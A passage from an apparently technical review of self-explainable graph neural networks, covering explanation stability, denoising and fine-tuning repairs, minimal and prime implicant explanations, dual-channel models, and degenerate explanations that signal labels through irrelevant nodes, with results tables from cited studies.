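With weak penalties, the correlation was relatively high for background edges, while motif edges stayed largely stable. The correlation for motif edges increased with β and was substantially higher by β = 0.5. At β = 1, where accuracy had dropped to 81 per cent, it could exceed the correlation for background edges. Too strong a penalty thus seems to make the important edges sensitive to their surroundings as well.

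This evidence fits the account but does not establish it. Two edges that meet at a node share one of the two vectors used to compute their scores, so their scores would tend to move together anyway. A correlation also does not show how far the scores moved. Tai and colleagues take the only moderate correlation among background edges as a sign that some of them have a signal keeping their scores low, but any other source of variation would also weaken the correlation.

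### Fine-tuning on the difference

One repair adds the difference between the two masks to the training loss. Tai and colleagues do this in two stages:

1. Train the model with its usual loss, then freeze the encoder.
2. Run the extractor on each graph to get M₁, and on the masked graph to get M₂.
3. Continue training the extractor and classifier with the loss below.

L = L(usual) + η · |M₁ − M₂|

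Here |M₁ − M₂| is the absolute difference between the masks, and η sets its weight. On BA-2Motifs, Tai and colleagues reduced this difference for SMGNN from 16.9 to 1.8 per cent.

The added term tends to move scores towards 0 or 1, because these are the easiest scores to repeat. A score stays within 0.05 of 0.5 only if the MLP's output on the second pass is between −0.2 and 0.2, but it stays within 0.05 of 0 for any output below −2.9, and within 0.05 of 1 for any output above 2.9. The classification loss keeps the scores of important edges near 1. SMGNN's conciseness penalty pulls background scores towards 0, while GAT has no such penalty, so its background scores can rise to 1.

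This happened to GAT on Mutagenicity. When Tai and colleagues added a conciseness penalty, the average score fell from nearly 100 to 9.6 per cent and the explanation AUC recovered from 81.8 to 98.3. But GAT with a size penalty is essentially SMGNN, and the published results for the two fine-tuned models are identical. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning needs the penalty, and is not evidence that fine-tuning works without it.

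Fine-tuning also made separately trained models agree more. For SMGNN, Tai and colleagues report that the distance between seeds fell from 10.4 to 3.5 edges on BA-2Motifs and from 16.1 to 7.2 on Benzene, a larger reduction than they got by averaging five models. The models' scores differ less once they all score the background edges near 0.

A model can also feed its explanations back into itself as part of making predictions. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly applies a model to its own explanations. The method improved classification accuracy on Spurious-Motif, especially when the misleading correlation was strong, and fine-tuning then improved the AUC in particular. The paper also proves that the best solutions to its objective are consistent across passes. However, a consistent solution is not necessarily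 a good one, since a mask of all ones is also consistent. Repetition could also entrench an early mistake. If the first pass suppresses the house and keeps the ladder, later passes receive even less of the house.

### Lowering the scores that moved

The other repair, self-denoising, leaves the extractor as it is. Tai and colleagues run a second pass and lower the score of each edge according to how far it moved:

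m̃ = max( 0, (1 − η · Δ) · m₁ )

where m₁ is the first-pass score, Δ is the absolute difference between the edge's two scores, and η is the strength of the correction. (This η is separate from the weight in the fine-tuning loss.)

Suppose an important edge scores 0.80 and then 0.78, while a background edge scores 0.90 and then 0.50. The first pass ranks them in the wrong order. With η = 0.5, the corrected scores are

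- important edge: (1 − 0.5 × 0.02) × 0.80 = 0.79
- background edge: (1 − 0.5 × 0.40) × 0.90 = 0.72

The order is now right. It changes whenever η exceeds

(0.90 − 0.80) / (0.90 × 0.40 − 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.29

With η = 0.2, for example, the background edge would still rank higher, at 0.83 against 0.80.

The correction works only if the unimportant edge's weight changes more than the important edge's. If the background edge had gone from 0.90 to 0.88, it would keep a score of 0.89 and still rank first. The formula also penalizes rises and falls alike, so an important edge that goes from 0.3 to 0.6 on the second pass ends up with a score of 0.26.

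A larger η corrects more errors but also moves the mask further from the masks the classifier was trained on. If there are two classes and the model samples each edge with its score as the probability, the average prediction changes by at most η times the sum of m₁ · Δ over all edges. For the two edges above, this limit is 0.19. With six edges like the unstable one, it exceeds 1, so it no longer constrains the change in a probability.

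Tai and colleagues therefore choose η by experiment. They freeze the extractor and encoder, train the classifier on the corrected masks for ten epochs, and select the η with the best validation accuracy. They also find that 0.5 and 1 work well as defaults.

The table compares the two repairs on models built on GIN. All values are in per cent. Higher AUC and lower Fid− are better. The denoising columns show results without retraining the classifier.

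| Model and data | AUC, original | AUC, denoised | AUC, fine-tuned | Fid−, original | Fid−, denoised | Fid−, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN on BA-2Motifs | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| SMGNN on Benzene | 84.4 | 88.1 | 90.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| SMGNN on Mutagenicity | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GSAT on Benzene | 90.7 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| GSAT on Mutagenicity | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
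| GAT on Mutagenicity | 91.7 | 93.1 | 81.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Denoising improved the AUC in all 16 combinations of four models and four data sets, by up to 3.9 points. Fine-tuning often did better, but for GAT in the last row it produced a perfect Fid− along with a much worse explanation, so a researcher who checked only Fid− would have chosen the wrong repair.

Denoising adds 4 to 6 per cent to the computation, far less than an ensemble does. Denoising each mask before averaging generally gave better results than averaging alone.

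Accuracy changed little after denoising but rose by up to eight points after the classifier's extra training. Some of that gain probably comes from the training itself. SMGNN's accuracy on BA-2Motifs stayed at 95.5 per cent after denoising and reached 100 per cent only with the retrained classifier, which suggests that the original classifier caused the remaining errors.

Denoising can also make Fid− worse. When CAL was run on Benzene with a different underlying network (GraphSAGE), Fid− rose from 6.2 to 14.8 per cent. Tai and colleagues attribute such results to CAL's use of the full graph for prediction, which means that lowering edge scores may just give its classifier an unfamiliar input.

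### Small changes to the input

The second pass can weaken most of a graph's edges at once. Input stability concerns much smaller changes, such as one extra edge or a slightly different feature value. If R is the explanation of a graph and R′ is the explanation after the change, the explanation is stable when

D(R, R′) ≤ δ

for a distance D and a small tolerance δ. The prediction has to stay the same, because a different prediction may well need a different explanation.

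The choice of D affects how stable an explanation looks. Suppose two explanations each contain ten edges of a 100-edge graph and have eight in common. The top-k overlap (shared edges divided by k) is 0.8. The Jaccard overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. The share of all edges on which the two masks differ is 4/100, or 0.04.

Researchers have tested input stability mainly on post hoc explainers. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) randomly rewired a few edges at a node or slightly changed its features, then measured how much the explanation changed. Each explanation kept the top 25 per cent of edges or features. The table shows results for a credit-default graph and a citation graph. Lower values are better in every column. Unfaithfulness is the average difference between the model's predictions with and without the mask.

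| Method | Instability, credit | Unfaithfulness, credit | Instability, citations | Unfaithfulness, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.376 | 0.020 | 0.378 | 0.431 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.376 | 0.430 |
| PGExplainer | 0.364 | 0.028 | 0.381 | 0.338 |
| GraphMASK | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.125 | 0.586 |

After a small change to the input, GNNExplainer's new selection of edges overlapped with its old one about as much as a random selection would. Two unrelated selections that each keep a quarter of the edges differ, on average, on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 of them, which matches GNNExplainer's instability. GraphMASK, which learns which of a GNN's messages are unnecessary, was far more stable. But on the citation graph it was also the least faithful of the nine methods tested, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose an explainer.

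Agarwal and colleagues also prove limits on how far some explanations can move. For an explanation made of gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each feature, the limit is

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ γ · ‖x′ − x‖

where x and x′ are the node's features before and after the change. The constant γ includes the norms of the network's weight matrices multiplied together, so it can grow quickly with depth. Three layers with a norm of 2 each contribute a factor of 8.

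Their limit for GraphMASK is more relevant to self-explainable GNNs because GraphMASK, like them, scores an edge from the vectors of its two nodes. The score can change by at most a constant times the change in those vectors. If the constant is 2 and the vectors change by 0.05, the score changes by at most 0.1. Under the top-k boundary rule, the selected edges are then guaranteed to stay the same only if the scores on either side of the cutoff differ by more than 0.2. Message passing may also have amplified the change before it reached the two vectors.

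*GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) added random edges to graphs and measured the Jaccard overlap between the explanations before and after. PGExplainer and RCExplainer, which train one explainer for many graphs, were more stable than GNNExplainer and CF², which fit each graph separately. The explanations changed most on IMDB-B, whose dense graphs have more edges to choose from.

They also ran each explainer with three seeds on the same trained GNN, and compared explanations of GNNs with different architectures. All explanations had ten edges. In the table, the chance column gives the approximate overlap of two random sets of ten edges in a graph of average size. The next three columns are averages over pairs of seeds, and the last compares explanations of a GCN and a GIN.

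| Data set | Chance | GNNExplainer, seeds | PGExplainer, seeds | RCExplainer, seeds | RCExplainer, GCN and GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| PROTEINS | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| IMDB-B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| AIDS | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

AIDS molecules have only about 16 edges on average, so any two ten-edge selections must overlap a lot, which partly explains the dataset's high values. GNNExplainer's explanations varied between seeds, but their quality barely changed. Kosan and colleagues take this as evidence that a prediction can have several equally good explanations.

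They suggest that training the GNN and explainer together might make explanations more stable, and cite GSAT as an example. Their benchmark covers only post hoc explainers, so it does not test this suggestion. The differences between retrained self-explainable models are a reason to doubt it, although those comparisons changed the model rather than the input.

Results on "stability" are easy to misread because the word has several meanings. Kosan and colleagues use it for all three of their comparisons, but only the comparison with added edges measures input stability. *On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods*, by Hajiramezanali, Maleki and colleagues, uses "consistency" for what others call input stability.

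### Attention weights

Models such as GAT give each neighbour of a node an attention weight, and people often read these weights as explanations. The weights around a node sum to 1, which makes them sensitive to new edges. Suppose three neighbours have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a new neighbour is added with the same attention score as the first. The weights become 0.33, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.33. The top two neighbours were the first and second and are now the first and the new one, so the top-k overlap is 0.5, even though the scores of the original neighbours have not changed.

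Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, propose a training method called FGAI to make attention more stable. It looks for new attention weights w̃ to replace the original weights w, with the loss

L = D(ỹ, y) + λ₁ · T(w̃, w) + λ₂ · max D(ỹ, ỹ′) + λ₃ · max T(w̃, w̃′)

D measures the difference between two predictions, and T is a smooth measure of how much two sets of top-k neighbours differ. The first two terms keep the predictions and top neighbours close to those of the original model. In the other two, the prime marks results computed after adding noise to the attention weights, and "max" means the worst noise up to a set size. FGAI therefore trains the model to resist changes in the attention weights, not in the graph, and a change to the graph could shift the weights by more than the training allowed for.

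To test it, they added edges and neighbours to a small number of nodes. These are the results for GAT on Amazon-Photo, a product graph, with accuracy in per cent:

| Version of GAT | Change in attention (×10⁻⁷) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.67 | 82 | 24 |
| With layer normalisation | 1.45 | 44 | 44 |
| With adversarial training | 1.46 | 85 | 82 |
| FGAI | 1.38 | 87 | 86 |

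FGAI had the steadiest attention here and the best accuracy. Layer normalisation made attention almost as steady, but the model's accuracy was below 50%. The attention values are tiny partly because Hu and colleagues divide them by the number of edges. They do not measure whether the top neighbours stayed the same.

The original GAT's accuracy fell from 82 to 24 per cent, so the added edges must have changed most of its predictions. If its attention reflects how the model makes its predictions, the attention should change when the predictions do, so this result is also not clear evidence of input instability. A fairer test would include only the nodes whose predicted label stayed the same.

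### Choosing how much stability matters

No explainer is best at everything, so *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) lets the user decide what to prioritise. Its post hoc method searches for the subgraph with the highest weighted sum of fidelity, interpretability and stability scores. Fidelity combines Fid+ and Fid−, and interpretability measures how well the subgraph matches a list of familiar motifs. To estimate stability, the method explains several slightly altered copies of the graph and gives a higher score to subgraphs that resemble those explanations.

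On MUTAG, stability rose with fidelity, but there was a trade-off between fidelity and familiar motifs. The stability weight had little effect on the stability score. The balance between the other two weights alone explained 68 or 92 per cent of the variation in that score, depending on how the researchers measured similarity, and adding the stability weight raised this by less than three percentage points.

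The stability weight mattered more on BA-2Motifs, but its effect depended on the similarity measure. With one measure, including the weight raised the explained variation in fidelity from 26 to 46 per cent but did not help explain the stability score. With the other, it raised the explained variation in stability from 66 to 76 per cent.

The definition of the stability score makes these results hard to interpret. For each altered copy, Verma and colleagues multiply the similarity between the two explanations by a reward based on the copy's fidelity and interpretability, and then add up the products. Two copies that each have a similarity of 0.8 add 0.8 to the score if their rewards are 0.5, but 1.6 if their rewards are 1, even though the explanations are equally similar in both cases. Part of the link between stability and fidelity on MUTAG therefore comes from how the score is defined, as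 Verma and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing fidelity with the similarities alone would show how much of the link remains.

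## Tasks in which no small subgraph is the reason

A model that explains its predictions with a small subgraph assumes that the reason for a label lies in one small part of the graph. BA-2Motifs and Spurious-Motif meet this condition because their generators attach the evidence as a separate shape. But a label can also depend on something the graph lacks, or on a count over all its nodes.

### A house, no house and a majority

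Suppose the task is to say whether a graph contains a house, and a 30-edge graph contains exactly one. The six edges of the house are enough to determine the answer. Deleting any of them destroys the house, but changes elsewhere do not.

When a model correctly labels a graph "no house", the reason is that the graph contains no house, which is also true of every part of it. A model that looks for the smallest subgraph with the right label can therefore highlight any single node. Deletion tests can't separate good explanations from bad ones, because deleting edges never creates a house, so every possible explanation, including the whole graph, is fully sufficient and completely unnecessary. If the test also allows additions, not even the whole graph is sufficient, because attaching a house would change the correct label. The extractor has to search the entire graph to rule out a house, and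 a highlighted node is no evidence that it did so properly.

In the third task, the model predicts whether a graph has more blue nodes than red. Suppose the graph has 30 blue nodes and 20 red ones. A single blue node already has a blue majority, so it gets the right label. But an explanation must contain at least 21 blue nodes, one more than the number of red nodes, to keep blue in the majority no matter which other nodes someone deletes. There are more than 14 million ways to choose 21 of the 30, and none is a better reason than the others. The two counts, 30 and 20, explain the label far better than any of these subgraphs.

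### Minimal and prime implicant explanations

In their work on SMGNN, Azzolin and colleagues formally define the two kinds of explanation in the majority example. Let f(G) be the label the model gives graph G.

- R is a minimal explanation if f(R) = f(G) and no smaller subgraph of G gets the same label.
- R is a prime implicant explanation if every graph between R and G gets the label f(G), and no proper part of R has this property.

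In the ideal case, GISST, GSAT and SMGNN aim for minimal explanations. Azzolin and colleagues called these "trivial explanations" in an earlier version of their paper and changed the name for publication. Prime implicants come from logic, where they are also called "sufficient reasons" or "abductive explanations", as Darwiche and Ji (2022) note in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*.

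A minimal explanation has to give the right label by itself, but a prime implicant must also keep giving it as the rest of the graph is added back piece by piece. The single blue node is not a prime implicant, because adding one red node produces a tie.

The two kinds coincide when the label says that something exists. More exactly, Azzolin and colleagues prove that every minimal explanation is a prime implicant if the condition has the form "there are nodes x₁, …, xₖ such that …", with no "for all nodes" in it, and the graph satisfies the condition. The smallest subgraph that satisfies it consists of the nodes that make it true, and those nodes are still there in any larger graph. "Contains a house" has this form. (Some other conditions work too, such as "contains exactly one red node".)

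The argument can fail for conditions that forbid an edge, if the extractor can drop individual edges. Suppose the condition is "contains a five-node cycle with no edge across it", and a graph contains both such a cycle and a house. The extractor can select the five outer edges of the house and leave out the sixth, which crosses the cycle. This selection gets the right label and is as small as possible, but it no longer satisfies the condition once the sixth edge is restored. The theorem still holds if the extractor must keep all edges between the nodes it selects.

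### A faithfulness of zero

Minimal explanations can have the worst possible faithfulness score even on very easy tasks. Azzolin and colleagues prove this with the label "has at least one edge". In a triangle, any one edge is a minimal explanation. That edge is perfectly sufficient, because the label holds whatever happens to the other two. But deleting it leaves the other two in place, so the label doesn't change. The necessity score is therefore zero, and so is the faithfulness score, which combines sufficiency and necessity. The same happens in every graph with more than one edge.

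They also show that an explanation has the highest possible sufficiency exactly when it contains a prime implicant, and a necessity above zero exactly when it overlaps with every prime implicant in the graph. Each edge of the triangle is a prime implicant, so only the whole triangle has a necessity above zero.

The second condition can favor strange explanations. In a graph with two separate houses, one complete house has a necessity of zero. Adding a single edge of the other house raises the necessity above zero, provided the test sometimes breaks both houses at once. Few people would find this seven-edge explanation more helpful, so a necessity of zero is not always a fault in the explanation. One house correctly explains why the graph got its label, but not what would have to change for it to get another. Darwiche and Ji define sufficient and necessary reasons separately, which keeps these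 two questions apart.

A more serious problem is that two different models can have the same minimal explanations. Suppose one model checks whether a graph has at least one edge, and another checks whether every node has an edge. Any single edge is a minimal explanation for either model when both output yes, and any single node is when both output no. Collecting explanations from many graphs doesn't help distinguish the models, because the explanations match on every graph where the models agree. If a graph has three nodes and only two of them share an edge, the second model outputs no because of the isolated node. A reader would expect the explanation to be that node, but each of the three nodes is equally a minimal explanation.

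Prime implicants do distinguish these two models. On the triangle, the first model's prime implicants are single edges, while the second's are pairs of edges, because it takes two edges to reach all three nodes.

### Why not use prime implicants instead

Prime implicants can be too large to read. For the model that checks whether every node has an edge, a prime implicant must include an edge at every node. In a graph with 100 nodes, that takes at least 50 edges.

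Small sufficient subgraphs are also hard to find. To check that six edges of a 30-edge graph are sufficient, a direct search has to run the model on those six edges with every combination of the other 24, which makes 2²⁴ graphs, or almost 17 million. Better algorithms can't remove the difficulty in general. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network's prediction is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. According to *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), a prime implicant, which is a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped, is easier to find. But *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that computing explanations with guarantees for single predictions remains NP-hard even in highly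 simplified settings.

Even a prime implicant guarantees the label only under deletions from G, because its definition considers no graph larger than G. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, use a stricter definition, under which an explanation is sufficient only if every graph that contains it, among all the graphs the model may have to classify, gets the same label. They prove that a method can provide such explanations for every graph if and only if no graph is contained in another with a different label.

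No subgraph can guarantee that a whole graph is connected, because a connected graph can be one piece of a disconnected graph. Similarly, the word "great" doesn't guarantee positive sentiment, because it is also part of "not great". In MUTAG, 14 per cent of molecules fit inside a molecule with the opposite label. One of them is a mutagenic molecule inside a non-mutagenic one, so neither the smaller molecule nor any part of it guarantees mutagenicity.

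Weinbauer and colleagues examined ten molecule, protein, peptide and text data sets, and in nine of them found pairs in which one graph fits inside another with a different label. In ENZYMES, a set of proteins, only 2.2 per cent of graphs fit inside one with a different label, but removing every conflict would mean relabelling 82 per cent of the data. They wrote about post hoc explainers, but their argument depends only on the labels and which graph fits inside which, so it applies equally to a self-explainable GNN that has learned the labels. The usual objection about unfamiliar inputs doesn't apply, because both graphs in each pair are real data.

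### Equal scores on molecules and sentences

When no small part of the graph is enough to determine the label, trained models often give every edge about the same score. Azzolin and colleagues created RedBlueNodes, a task in which the model must predict whether a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue. GSAT classified 99 per cent of the graphs correctly, but it scored most edges close to 0.3, the reference value r for this data set, so almost no edge stood out by GSAT's own standard. SMGNN was just as accurate, and its scores were also too close together to suggest a cutoff.

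LECI and GSAT also score nearly the same on LBAPcore and SST2, the molecule and sentence datasets on which architectural repairs did so badly. Azzolin and colleagues found that an ordinary GIN, which doesn't select a subgraph, did about as well on the test data. Selecting a subgraph evidently gave LECI and GSAT little or no advantage. The GIN scored 69.7 on LBAPcore, compared with 71 for LECI and 70 for GSAT, and 79.7 on SST2, compared with 83 for LECI and 79 for GSAT.

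Pushing the models towards their explanations made things worse. The table shows the results when the models had to use hard scores of 0 or 1.

| Model and data | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, hard | Faithfulness, soft | Faithfulness, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI on LBAPcore | 71 | 72 | 43 | 24 |
| LECI on SST2 | 83 | 83 | 26 | 18 |
| GSAT on LBAPcore | 70 | 71 | 40 | 28 |
| GSAT on SST2 | 79 | 80 | 22 | 17 |

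Accuracy held up here, but also adding the explanation readout and local aggregation reduced LECI's accuracy on LBAPcore to 59 and its faithfulness to 21. Azzolin and colleagues argue that when no small subgraph is the reason for the label, a model can only discard useful information or spread its weight evenly over the graph.

There is reason to expect this for SST2, because its node features are word vectors from a BERT-like language model, which computes each vector from the whole sentence. A word's vector can contain information about words that the mask has removed, so the highlighted words may not be the ones that mattered. LBAPcore is less clear. Researchers presume that its labels depend on particular chemical groups, so equal scores could also mean that the extractor failed to find them.

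### A rule beside the subgraph

If some reasons are counts, a model could state them as counts. Azzolin and colleagues propose a Dual-Channel GNN, which makes two predictions and combines them:

f(G) = a( f₁(G), f₂(G) )

f₂(G) = σ( W · Σ x(v) )

The subgraph channel f₁ is an ordinary self-explainable GNN, such as GSAT. The rule channel f₂ ignores the edges. It adds up the features x(v) of all nodes, multiplies the totals by a small set of weights W and applies the sigmoid. On RedBlueNodes, the totals are the numbers of red and blue nodes. With weights of 1 and −1, the graph with 20 red and 30 blue nodes has a weighted sum of −10, so the output is close to 0 and the channel predicts a blue majority. A reader can read the rule "at least as many red as blue" directly from these weights, and the trained models learned weights of this form.

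The combining function a is a small network that learns how much each channel matters. Training pushes the channels' outputs towards 0 or 1 so that the combining network cannot extract extra information from intermediate values such as 0.63. This mattered on TopoFeature, where a graph is positive if it contains a cycle and at least two red nodes. When outputs were pushed towards 0 or 1, the rule channel's threshold averaged 1.23 red nodes, which in whole numbers means two or more. Without this, accuracy was still 95 per cent, but the threshold averaged 0.17, which does not match the requirement of at least two red nodes.

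Azzolin and colleagues switched off each channel in turn to check which one the model relied on. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the version built on GSAT. GOODMotif resembles Spurious-Motif and has three classes.

| Data set | GSAT alone | Both channels | Subgraph channel off | Rule channel off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | 99 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| TopoFeature | 99 | 100 | 50 | 60 |
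| GOODMotif | 93 | 93 | 34 | 93 |

The two-channel model used the rule for counting, the subgraph for motifs and both for the mixed task. The rule also carried over better to new graphs. When the graphs in TopoFeature grew from at most 80 nodes to 250, SMGNN's accuracy fell to 55 per cent, while the two-channel version reached 93 per cent. The second channel did not help consistently on GOODMotif. Adding it to SMGNN raised accuracy from 65 to 82 per cent on one set of new bases but lowered it from 62 to 43 per cent on another.

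The gains on real data were small, at most two points (on AIDS and Graph-SST2), and accuracy on BBBP dropped slightly. The most instructive case is AIDS, where the task is to predict activity against HIV. When Azzolin and colleagues gave the rule channel access to the number of atoms and penalised complicated rules, it learned to separate the classes at about 13 atoms, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 99. No highlighted subgraph could have shown this. The rule reflects how the data set was put together more than activity against HIV, and a chemist would need to know that before trusting the model.

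The rule channel is readable only if the features are. A weighted sum of colours or atoms makes sense to a person, but a weighted sum of the word vectors in Graph-SST2 does not, even though GSAT's two-channel version relied on the rule there. With GISST as the subgraph channel, models trained with different seeds used different channels on AIDS and Graph-SST2 without losing accuracy, so the kind of explanation a user sees can depend on the seed. Using two channels also doesn't help explain an absence such as "no house", because this is a fact about edges, which the rule channel ignores, and the subgraph channel still has nothing to highlight.

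### The case for subgraphs

A subgraph is a very good explanation for tasks with a real local motif. Many chemical questions are plausibly of this kind, such as whether a molecule contains a known toxic group. The subgraph is small enough to check by eye, and the theorem about existence conditions guarantees that the ideal version is sufficient. Azzolin and colleagues consider minimal explanations optimal for these tasks, and they designed the two-channel model to keep them.

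Some tasks guarantee a small subgraph that justifies the answer for only one of the two classes. In the Benzene dataset, a highlighted ring justifies "contains a benzene ring", but no comparable subgraph justifies "contains none". BA-2Motifs gives each class its own shape, so good results on it provide little evidence about how a model explains an absence.

It also describes a perfect model, and trained models can fall well short of that. Azzolin and colleagues compared the faithfulness of each explanation before and after randomly shuffling its scores. On GOODMotif, where the label does depend on a motif, shuffling made no difference to the faithfulness of SMGNN's explanations, and GSAT's shuffled explanations were still 78 per cent as faithful as the real ones.

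## Subgraphs that signal the label without containing the evidence

A single blue node is a poor explanation for a count of blue and red nodes, but its colour is at least relevant to the task. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) show that a self-explainable GNN can give a much worse explanation, which they call degenerate. The extractor infers the label from the whole graph, then signals it to the classifier by selecting a particular irrelevant node. The classifier does predict from the selected node, as designed, but the node doesn't show a reader why the graph has that label.

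### One node for each label

The example is a synthetic data set called RBGV. Each of its 5,000 graphs has randomly connected red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node that have no edges. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red. The green and violet nodes don't help predict the label, because every graph contains exactly one of each.

A model can still classify every graph correctly while showing only green and violet nodes. Its extractor counts the colours, then selects the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node if not. Its classifier outputs "positive" for violet and "negative" for green.

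| Red nodes | Blue nodes | Selected node | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | Green | Negative |
| 7 | 11 | Violet | Positive |
| 9 | 9 | Green | Negative |

If the classifier always received both nodes, it would do no better than chance. It infers the label from the extractor's choice of node, and the explanation doesn't show the counting behind that choice. In a lending model, an extractor could similarly use an applicant's ethnicity to choose between two harmless nodes found in every application.

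### Why the loss allows it

Azzolin and colleagues prove that five models can reach their lowest possible loss with such a code: GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The graph fully determines the correct label.
- The extractor is hard, so it gives each node one of only two scores. A selected node gets 1. Every other node gets 0 in CAL and SMGNN, or the reference value r in GSAT, LRI and GMT-lin.
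- The explanation contains at least one node.
- Every graph contains the same set of nodes, one for each label. Azzolin and colleagues call this an anchor set, and the green and violet nodes form one.

Take the graph with 12 red and 8 blue nodes, which has 22 nodes in all. The classifier is always right and fully confident, so the classification loss is zero and only the conciseness penalty remains. In GSAT with r = 0.7, each selected node adds 0.36 to the penalty and the others add nothing. In SMGNN, each selected node adds 1/22. Before multiplying by the penalty weight, the totals are:

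| Explanation | GSAT penalty | SMGNN penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Green node | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| All red and blue nodes | 7.13 | 0.91 |

The penalty for showing all 20 nodes that the extractor counted is 20 times the penalty for showing only the green node. No explanation can have a lower penalty than one that shows a single node, so the code is optimal. The same calculation applies to LRI and GMT-lin, which use the same penalty as GSAT.

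CAL has no size penalty, but all three terms of its loss can reach zero. The explanation's classifier can predict the label from the code. The complement's classifier can assign every class equal probability, whatever its input. If it also represents every complement by a vector of zeros, then combining the explanation with another graph's complement changes nothing.

The theorem shows that this solution exists, but not that training will find it. For instance, a single red node would have the same penalty as the green one. The proof for GSAT also treats the scores as fixed weights, so the classifier receives green at 1 and violet at 0.7 and can compare them. But GSAT samples its mask during training. If it kept or dropped each node, the violet node would also be present in 70 per cent of passes, and the classifier would have to guess. GSAT's sampled values can lie between 0 and 1, so a classifier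 could in principle still distinguish a constant 1 from anything lower, but the sampling probably makes the code harder to learn.

Azzolin and colleagues also extend the result to subgraphs that do not occur in every graph. Each label then has its own list of subgraphs, no subgraph is on two lists, and every graph contains at least one subgraph from its label's list. If the real evidence is at least as large as the largest listed subgraph, signalling with the listed subgraphs gives a loss no higher than showing the evidence. In molecules that all contain carbon and hydrogen, one carbon atom could stand for "mutagenic" and one hydrogen atom for "not mutagenic", and both are smaller than a nitro group.

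### The same node for opposite labels

A second model could select the violet node for negative graphs and the green node for positive ones, with a classifier that reverses the mapping from node to label. It would make the same predictions and have the same loss, but the green node would explain "negative" in one model and "positive" in the other.

If each training run settled on one of the two codes at random, two runs would be equally likely to agree on every graph or on none. Averaging the masks of many runs would give both nodes a score of about 0.5 in every graph, whatever its label. This average would be useless as an explanation, but it would show that the models do not all use the same code.

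### Why standard tests accept the green node

Take the green explanation of the graph with 12 red and 8 blue nodes. Several of the usual faithfulness measures would accept it:

- Fid− keeps only the green node. With no red or blue nodes left, blue is not in the majority, so the extractor selects green again and the label stays negative.
- RFid− deletes random edges from the complement, which does not change the number of nodes of each colour.
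- Suf, as the 2026 paper implements it, replaces the complement with one from another graph with the same label. Blue is not in the majority there either.
- Fid+ deletes the green node. The extractor can no longer send its signal, the classifier's output moves to 0.5, and the green node appears to be necessary.

Requiring both a good Fid− and a good Fid+ would not help, since the green node passes both. Necessity tests are generally unsuitable for finding label codes, because the classifier needs the code.

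### The extension sufficiency test

Azzolin and colleagues propose a broader measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation R, deletes any combination of other nodes and edges, and records the largest change in the prediction:

EST(R, G) = max d( f(G), f(G′) ), over all graphs G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

In the example, the test can keep the green node and delete five of the 12 red ones. That leaves 7 red and 8 blue nodes, so the extractor selects violet and the label changes to positive. The green node is present both before and after the deletion, so the prediction must depend on something else.

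Most measures average over the changed graphs, but EST takes the maximum. If one deletion in 50 flips the label and the other 49 have no effect, the average change is small, but the maximum shows that the explanation was not sufficient. The algorithm samples deletions because there are too many to try them all. It keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then does the same with the edges.

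Developers can also deliberately train models to show irrelevant subgraphs as explanations, with little loss of accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues used such models as a benchmark because every explanation is known to be false, so an ideal measure would reject 100 per cent of them. A sufficiency measure rejects an explanation if any of up to 50 changes to the rest of the graph alters the prediction or makes it highly uncertain. A necessity measure rejects an explanation if any change to it leaves the prediction the same.

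The table shows some of the rates as percentages. The sentences come from Graph-SST2, but the researchers gave each one exactly one comma and one full stop, each represented as an isolated node with a fixed vector. CF is counterfactual fidelity, which is measured by replacing the mask with random scores.

| Model and data | Fid− | Fid+ | Suf | RFid− | CF | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN on RBGV | 12 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 48 |
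| GSAT on RBGV | 12 | 15 | 3 | 11 | 50 | 49 |
| SMGNN on MNIST superpixels | 88 | 58 | 99 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| GSAT on Mutagenicity | 21 | 5 | 99 | 70 | 68 | 94 |
| SMGNN on sentences | 8 | 44 | 14 | 4 | 23 | 54 |
| DIR on sentences | 50 | 9 | 12 | 5 | 42 | 49 |

EST had the highest rate, or came within a few points of it, in all 12 combinations of model and data. Each of the other measures in the table failed badly on at least one combination. For example, RFid− rejected none of SMGNN's explanations on RBGV, although all of them were false.

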